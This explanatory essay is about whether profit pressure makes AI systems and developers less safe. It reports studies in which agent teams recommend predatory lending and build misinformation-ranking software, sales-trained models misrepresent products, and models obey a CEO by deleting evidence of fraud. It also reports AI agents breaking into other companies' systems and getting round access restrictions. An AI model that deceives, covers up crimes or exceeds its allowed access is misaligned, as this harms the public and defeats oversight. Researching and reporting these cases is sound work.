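The experiment measures a shift in judgment rather than a rise in mistakes, because nobody could be certain which answers were right. When a document described an obvious danger, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model escalated it, whatever its goal. But the stalling of GM's Cobalts, like the experiment's less obvious cases, was a warning that people could easily explain away.

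### A team of careful agents

Each of So's models worked alone. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and several partners, compared single agents with teams to find out whether a team of well-behaved agents would also behave well.

Ten of the twelve tasks were consulting jobs modelled on cases where US authorities had punished companies, including Wells Fargo and Volkswagen. Each team consisted of copies of one language model, with different instructions for managers, specialists and interns. They emailed one another and produced a proposal for the client. The other two tasks were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

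With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. On the consulting tasks, they scored 0.55 higher on business goals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of the ethics gap arose because single agents more often refused the job, which earned them top marks for ethics. After Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points, about 78 percent of the original.

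In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from its most profitable borrowers. These were often poorer households and members of minorities who kept refinancing their loans and paying late fees. A single agent refused and proposed fairer loans, but a team of agents recommended concentrating on postcodes where household incomes were below $45,000, offering loans that customers would refinance every 18 months, and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators.

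Shen and colleagues read the teams' messages to find out why this happened. One reason was that each agent in a team did only part of the work, while a single agent working alone saw the whole problem. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did their part without considering them.

In the clearest example, from one attempt at the news software, one agent wrote in the documentation that the system should limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Of the 50 articles the team's system recommended, 88 percent were misinformation, compared with 20 percent for a single agent's version. The team's list also attracted 4.1 million simulated views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's. Neither agent on the team had seen the other's work, much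 as different people at GM knew different parts of the explanation for the airbag failures.

The other reason was that objections did not spread. Some agents emailed colleagues about ethical problems, but the colleagues ignored the emails and then left the senders off later messages. Agents in the software teams had to approve one another's work, but they tended to run the existing tests and approve it without looking for conflicts. Shen and colleagues also say that fixes based on review failed, but they give no figures from testing them.

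Shen and colleagues tried 90 consulting teams of different sizes and structures and found only small differences between, for example, hierarchies and flat teams. The agents' instructions mattered more. Teams with more agents told to ignore ethics scored lower on ethics and higher on business.

Part of the trade-off between business and ethics was built into the tests. Shen and colleagues wrote the software tasks so that no solution could fully meet both goals. On the consulting tasks, proposals lost points for business value if they replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one. An agent that steered the bank away from its poorest customers could lose business points for the same decision that earned it ethics points. The results are good evidence that these teams more readily gave clients what they asked for, but weak evidence that ethical plans make less money.

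The AI judges' ethics scores are better supported. Paid participants rated the ethics of 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents. However, only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters were ethicists.

Results for other models were mixed. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on the consulting tasks shrank from 0.48 to less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it nearly disappeared on the sepsis task. It did not shrink on the news task, because single agents and teams improved equally. Claude Sonnet 4 had large gaps, like Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, and teams of GPT-5-Mini often did worse on business because the agents failed to format their emails correctly.

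The summary on Anthropic's website has a more cautious title that fits these results better, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* similarly concludes from real incidents that a group of agents may lack safety properties that each member has.

### Training on what sells

A company can also shape a model by training it on whatever wins customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried this with two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model wrote two sales pitches for a real product, and another language model, playing 20 different customers, chose between them. They then trained each model on the pitch that most customers preferred. They did the same with campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about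 news events.

This closely resembles the selection that Alchian described. Nobody rewarded the model for lying, and it was instructed to stay truthful. But the customers saw only the pitches, so a false claim carried no penalty if it sounded good. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

El and Zou used GPT-4o to check for false or harmful content in messages the model wrote before and after training. The table shows the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o found a problem. The last column gives the results when the model had also learned to predict the audience's comments.

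| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

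Most of the rates rose, but El and Zou mainly stress the relative increases, which can make small changes look large. For example, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by 57 percent, from about 9 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The training also barely improved its sales, since customers preferred the trained version to the original only 50.08 percent of the time.

The strongest result is for Qwen's social media posts, in which disinformation nearly tripled as the posts became more popular. Llama's posts also became more popular, but the disinformation in them fell by more than a quarter. So training a model to please an audience does not always make it less truthful.

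The paper's abstract also combines figures from different models. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the version of Llama that gained 6.3 percent in sales showed only a 5.7 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0 percent rise came from a version that gained 5.9 percent in sales.

El and Zou repeated the experiment, describing the customers, voters and readers by age, income and education instead of by life story. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not, and posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became slightly less common.

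Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them over the original model's in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons, but this does not show that false claims persuaded them. Real buyers can also return a case that turns out not to be silicone. Both pitches in each training contest came from the same model, so the experiment had no rival firms or shrinking margins and cannot show how strongly a real market would push toward false claims.

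El and Zou also tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's service. OpenAI blocked the election task but had no similar restriction on sales or social media. Its rule applies to everyone who uses the service, but a campaign could still download Qwen or Llama and train it privately.

### Orders to hide a crime

In all of these experiments, the harm came from goals that sounded ordinary. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested what happens when a company's chief executive plainly wants to do wrong. He assigned 16 models to monitor messages at an invented financial firm and told them to protect its profits. The messages suggested that an employee had discovered fraud and that the chief executive had hurt him. The chief executive then asked each model to delete the employee's messages.

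Three-quarters of the models obeyed in at least half of their ten attempts, and the rest never obeyed. Many of those that obeyed described the apparent crimes in their reasoning and cited the firm's profits or legal risk as reasons to hide them.

This is obedience to a misaligned principal. Because the chief executive intended the harm, it is weak evidence about harm that nobody intends. But it is relevant to one check on companies, the chance that someone will refuse. A company that wanted an obedient model could have chosen one of the twelve, just as a dangerous project needs only one willing engineer out of eight.

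The results also partly support the worry that copies of one model would all make the same choice. Eleven of the sixteen models did the same thing every time, with seven always deleting the evidence and four always refusing.

Rivasseau's experiment cannot show that the profit goal caused the obedience, because it had no version without that goal. In the prompt, Rivasseau also told the models to obey the chief executive, warned them that staff might be disloyal, and said that deleting messages could protect the firm from criminal liability. Rivasseau added the point about liability after one of the models gave the same justification in an early trial. A model that followed the prompt might have been putting profit first, deferring to authority or playing its part in a story. So's experiment isolates the effect of the goal much better, because his models read the same documents with and without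 it.

Small changes to the story also affected whether the models obeyed. In early trials, GPT-4.1 refused if the chief executive openly mentioned murder, but it obeyed every time in the final version, which only hinted at murder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never obeyed in the final version, but sometimes did in early trials when the signs of injury were fainter.

### What staged tests can miss

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. It might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or delete the evidence because it thinks the victim is fictional. Rivasseau repeated his experiment with the four models that had always refused and asked them whether they were in a test. Claude Sonnet 4 said yes every time, and GPT-5.2 said yes seven times out of ten. The question itself was a hint, so these answers do not prove that the models had suspected a test the first time.

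El and Zou, Shen and colleagues, and So also used language models to judge the results, though they all compared some of the judgments with people's. In So's study, the models' judgments matched those of two human reviewers about as well as the reviewers' judgments matched each other. El and Zou's checker was less reliable at detecting posts that encouraged harmful behaviour, missing 4 of the 10 that people identified. Rivasseau classified all 160 answers himself, so his results depend on one person's judgment rather than a model's.

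The tests also leave out much of what surrounds a decision in a real company. The models in So's tests saw one document at a time, with no colleague to ask and no memory of last year's accidents. A person reading a model's report might have noticed that it played down a danger, or might have preferred not to know. None of the experiments varied how much the owners stood to lose, so they cannot show whether limited liability would affect an AI manager's decisions.

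### Newer models

The models in these experiments all date from January 2026 or earlier, and developers have since replaced many of them. The experiments suggest that newer models often behave better, but not always. GPT-4.1 deleted the evidence in all ten of Rivasseau's trials, whereas the newer GPT-5.2 never did and tried to get help for the employee every time. Grok 3 obeyed ten times and Grok 4 five times. But Gemini 3 Pro obeyed nine times, one fewer than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

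Letting a model reason for longer may also help. In a small follow-up by So, the profit goal made o4-mini about 20 percentage points more likely to accept the expert's reassurance at its usual setting, but only about 3 points more likely when it reasoned for longer. He ran only ten trials of each combination, so he treats the result as preliminary.

Developers may also have trained newer models on similar stories. Rivasseau adapted his scenario from a published experiment by Anthropic, and he suspects this helps explain why Anthropic's models and two of OpenAI's resisted it. A model that has learned to refuse a chief executive who is obviously covering up a crime may still play down a borderline accident report. A model that reports the accident when working alone may also fail to do so in a team.

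A company could check this for the models and prompts it uses. The prompts, documents and scoring guides for So's main experiment are public, and he estimates that rerunning all 3,600 trials would cost about $123.

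## AI developers that tried to bind themselves against profit

A company that uses a language model can change the model's prompt, but the developer decides how to train the model and when to release it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, feared that an ordinary company would put profit first in those decisions. Both companies are useful tests of the argument because their founders knew about the pressure to make money and tried to design against it.

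### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI are now both public benefit corporations, a type of company that Delaware created in 2013. The directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The mission in OpenAI's charter is to make sure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone.

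If the leaking depot were a public benefit corporation, its directors could buy the £20,000 precaution and say openly that they were doing it for the neighbours. They would not have to pretend that it would pay for itself, a pretence Hart and Zingales object to. But they could consider the neighbours, decide that the shareholders' money mattered more, and turn the precaution down. The law does not set how much weight each interest should get, and the business judgment rule would usually protect the directors either way.

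The neighbours could not use this duty to challenge the decision, because only shareholders can sue to enforce it. According to CNA, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2 percent of the stock or $2 million worth of it, alone or as a group. At Anthropic's listing price, 2 percent would have cost about $22 billion, but $2 million would have bought about 24,000 shares. A thousand worried people could have qualified by investing $2,000 each, though they would still have had to persuade a judge to overrule the board. The company must report on its progress towards its public benefit at least every two years, but the report does not have to be independently checked.

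Delaware judges have decided very few cases about public benefit corporations. Etsy, an online marketplace, said in 2017 that legal uncertainty was one reason it had not become one. In 2026 a judge ruled that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to get the highest reasonable price when they sell it, so they could choose a cleaner bidder who offered slightly less. *Revlon* stops directors of ordinary corporations from doing this.

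*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that scholars doubt the public benefit corporation form adds much, since the business judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary corporations who take other people's interests into account. The form helps directors who want to be careful but puts little pressure on those who don't.

### From donations to capped profits

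OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. It had no shareholders, so its directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose. To raise more money for its research, it set up for-profit subsidiaries under the nonprofit's control and sold stakes in them. It advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and capped their profits at up to 100 times their investment.

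Microsoft invested $13 billion, so the cap on its profits could have been as high as $1.3 trillion. OpenAI would have had to become one of the largest companies in the world before the cap cost Microsoft anything. Until an investor reaches its cap, it wants higher profits just as much as an uncapped investor does. OpenAI's staff also moved to the subsidiaries and received equity.

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. No investor had the votes to overrule the directors. But many of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left, and their replacements came mostly from senior positions in government and the technology industry.

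*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the episode to argue that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong group. In Hart and Zingales's model of amoral drift, the pressure to put profit first comes from shareholders and takeover bidders. The two AI developers limited their shareholders' power but gave large stakes in future profits to those they could not do without, mainly engineers with rare skills and the technology companies that supply computing power. The chapter calls this group "superstakeholders".

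Reformers usually want boards to protect stakeholders such as workers and neighbours, but engineers whose shares could make them rich have power over the board themselves. They don't need a vote, because if enough of them resign, the directors will be left with a company that can't do anything. Employees' ability to resign is usually a restraint on companies because it might stop a harmful project, but it can also stop a board from slowing a profitable one.

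The crisis shows that staff and a supplier could defeat a board with full legal authority. It is weaker evidence that they did so for money. Investors were then preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so many of the staff had a lot of money to lose. But they may also have liked Altman, or distrusted directors who had barely explained themselves.

The dismissal was also not clearly about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said they had aimed to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety.

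### OpenAI since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little real control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan, and the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025 was stronger.

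OpenAI has removed its old profit caps. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

The charter also has an unusual clause requiring the board to consider only the mission, and not the interests of shareholders, on questions of safety and security. This goes further than the balancing the law requires, since it gives profit no weight. But its effect depends on who decides which questions are about safety. Suppose a team wants to delay a launch by three months to repeat a test that the model narrowly passed. The board could apply the clause or avoid it, depending on whether managers described the choice as a safety question about the test or a commercial one about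 the launch date. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the initial decision about whether a model is safe enough to release.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Aprill says that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two of the foundation's directors are meant to be more independent of the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

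OpenAI's charitable origins also give the public an enforcer that Anthropic's structure lacks. In Delaware, the attorney general can sue if a nonprofit's directors neglect its purpose, but donors cannot. That was one difficulty for Elon Musk, an early donor who now owns a rival developer. He sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed its mission by working with Microsoft to make money. The attorneys general needed neither shares nor a past donation to act, and they could bargain for the foundation's powers before the new structure took effect. California's lawsuit against the foundation in November 2026 suggests that this supervision continued after the agreement.

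### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up their own company the next year. Their main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose most of its directors. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
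|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through an LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The trust elects four of the seven directors. The general vote decides the other three seats and most shareholder proposals. Each founder has one vote on how to use the only Class F share, so any four of them can outvote all the public shareholders together.

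These rules block the kind of takeover central to Hart and Zingales's model. A bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9 percent of the general vote and no say over the trust's four seats.

The trust's power is indirect, because it cannot dismiss the chief executive itself and can only elect directors who might. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the prospectus does not make clear who would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company until enough of them have left, after which the trust would take over.

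The trust was also slow to use its right to a majority of the board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicted that it would gain control of the board by 2025, because Anthropic had already raised enough money to trigger the change. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, says the trust gained its majority on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

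*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty by 7 October. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The vacancy could therefore have given him the deciding vote on the question the trust was set up to settle.

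### The listing of November 2026

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering up to then. The shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

The new shareholders have little power, but the listing gave staff and suppliers more to gain from profit. Thousands of employees became millionaires, and non-founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computing power, each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion. Six chip and technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale. These figures come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation,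 but has pared gains since* (2026).

The suppliers' contracts with Anthropic may matter more than their shares in it. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Many of the contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the computers.

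This limits how long Anthropic could hold back a new model. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received about $79 billion more from the listing. Together, these would cover the first year's commitments three times over, even with no revenue, so a pause of several months should not threaten the company. But more than $800 billion falls due later, and Anthropic will have to sell far more than it does now to pay it. Contracts signed in 2026 could therefore determine how quickly the company must grow in 2030, regardless of who elected its directors.

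Staff might resist the pressure for profit. Many joined because Anthropic advertises its concern for safety, and its founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. Mowshowitz says employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they too have pledged. The pledges make it less likely that anyone will take risks to get rich, but donors still have an interest in a high share price, because someone who wants to fund malaria nets can buy twice as many if the share price doubles.

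### Who watches the guardians

Rules that protect a board from profit-seeking shareholders also protect it from everyone else. Fried and Reiter warned in 2026 that the people meant to guard a company's mission may answer to no one. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs the trust is not public. Anthropic's legal advisers have said that the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can sue to enforce the agreement. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders may well sue trustees who damage the company, but are unlikely to sue trustees who approve something dangerous and profitable.

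Frazier calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which could preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic can claim an exemption from a Nasdaq rule requiring an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

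The founders are guardians with a large financial stake. Each holds roughly 243 million Class A shares, by the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those shares were worth about $20 billion at the listing price, so each founder would keep about $4 billion even after giving away 80 percent.

A founder with extra votes can also block shareholders who are more cautious than he is. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Hart and Zingales would have let the shareholders vote on the issue and be heard. Anthropic's structure relies on seven founders and five trustees being wiser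 than the people who buy its shares. They may well be wiser in 2026, but that will be harder to count on once the founders have gone.

### What the two developers did in 2026

*Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute (Lévesque, 2026), compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, whose parent is an ordinary for-profit corporation. All three say they want to benefit humanity, but Lévesque argues that they put their financial interests first whenever the two conflict, whatever their structure, because training and running AI systems costs so much that they must keep raising money.

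Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 supports her. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. Nothing in the company's structure prevented the change. The promise was voluntary, the trust had not yet appointed a majority of the board, and no outsider could have sued to enforce the duty to balance interests.

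Competition explains the change best, since whether the promise still applied depended on Anthropic's lead over competitors. A developer that pauses alone loses customers and may not make anyone safer. But Anthropic's mission could have led it to the same decision. If its managers believe they are more careful than their rivals, they can argue that humanity is better off with Anthropic among the leading developers. This argument is hard to disprove, and managers at every rival can tell themselves the same thing.

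Dario Amodei called in September for the whole industry to control its pace. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow down only if others slow down too. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. Anthropic could drop this promise as it dropped the earlier one. The main difference is that investors might now sue if they could show that the company had misled them.

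OpenAI's conduct in the same year fits Lévesque's claim less well. In July some of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September another agent got round a restriction on internet access, and OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. According to a Reuters report of 28 September, it then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within the limits its users set in internal tests. Anthropic, whose models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

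These decisions cost money, but they have several possible explanations. Publicity probably mattered in August, because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The law mattered too, since a company whose software breaks into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and investigations. Self-interest may explain the shelved model, because few businesses would pay for an agent that ignores its instructions.

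OpenAI's charter clause and safety committee may also have played a part. The clause would have let directors shelve the model without worrying about shareholders, and the committee could have forced them to do so. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether either did. Aprill observes that companies like these do not have to publish much about how they govern themselves.

A danger that customers never notice would test the structures better. Suppose a model served its users perfectly but made it slightly easier for a stranger to build a weapon, and a rival was about to release something similar. Holding the model back would earn the developer no praise and protect no sales. If the developer held it back anyway, and could show that its trustees or safety committee had insisted, that would be much better evidence that its structure works than any of the pauses of 2026.

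### A loss no developer could pay

None of these structures changes how much the owners can lose. Suppose an AI system caused ten million deaths. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, the loss would be $100 trillion, nearly as much as the world produces in a year.

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so its owners could lose at most that much, less than 2 percent of the disaster's $100 trillion in damage. A precaution that cut the chance of the disaster by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $10 billion to everyone together, but only $175 million to the owners. If it cost $1 billion, owners who cared only about money would refuse to pay for it, as at the depot. Victims would probably collect much less than $1.75 trillion, because most of a developer's value lies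 in future sales that a disaster would wipe out.

Making shareholders liable in proportion to their shares, as Hansmann and Kraakman proposed, would help only a little. Amazon and Google would each owe about $9 trillion for their stakes in Anthropic, which is more than the $5.1 trillion that Apple, the most valuable company in the S&P 500 index, was worth.

The people who run an AI developer might die in such a disaster themselves, which should make them more careful than the depot's owners. But it does not make them careful enough, because a manager who values his own life highly still leaves out nearly all of the other ten million lives when he weighs the risk.

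### Penalties for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way round this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a smaller accident might have been much worse, he would have courts add punitive damages large enough to cover the risk of a disaster that nobody could pay for. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would not require either. He would also hold developers strictly liable for the harm their most dangerous systems cause.

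Let q be the yearly chance of a disaster, H the harm it would do, A the most the owners can lose, and n the yearly chance of a near miss that reaches court. The owners ignore an expected loss of q × (H − A) a year. To make them take it into account, the penalty for each near miss would have to be

q × (H − A) / n.

Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 trillion disaster and a 5% chance of a near miss, and that the developer is worth $1.75 trillion. The owners ignore about $9.8 billion a year in expected harm that the company could not pay for, so the penalty for a near miss would be about $197 billion. A company of Anthropic's size could pay that, but a developer worth $5 billion could not, so Weil would also make developers carry more insurance the more dangerous their systems are. An insurer that faced such claims would want to inspect a model before its release.

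The formula works only if the same precautions prevent both near misses and disasters. A developer might escape the penalty by training its models to avoid the small, embarrassing failures that lead to lawsuits, while leaving the larger danger as it was. A disaster could also happen without an earlier near miss to punish.

Judges and juries would also have to estimate q. In the example, the penalty could be about $2 trillion if they put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, or about $2 billion if they put it at 1 in a million. People who have studied AI for years disagree about that chance by at least as much. A jury might therefore set a penalty that bankrupts a careful developer or has little effect on a reckless one.

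American law would also have to change. In 2003 the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the near miss had done $20 million of damage, a penalty of $197 billion would be nearly 10,000 times as large. Some states, including California and New York, do not let a company insure against punitive damages, because insurance would weaken the punishment. Insurers also have no record of AI disasters to base prices on. As with the depot, insurance does little for safety if insurers cannot check the precautions.

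A developer facing a $197 billion penalty would also have a strong reason to keep a near miss quiet. DuPont kept its research on PFOA secret when far less money was at stake. Weil's proposal would work less well for a failure that only the developer's own staff had seen than for an accident like the one in July 2026, where the victim was another technology company that noticed the attack and told the public.
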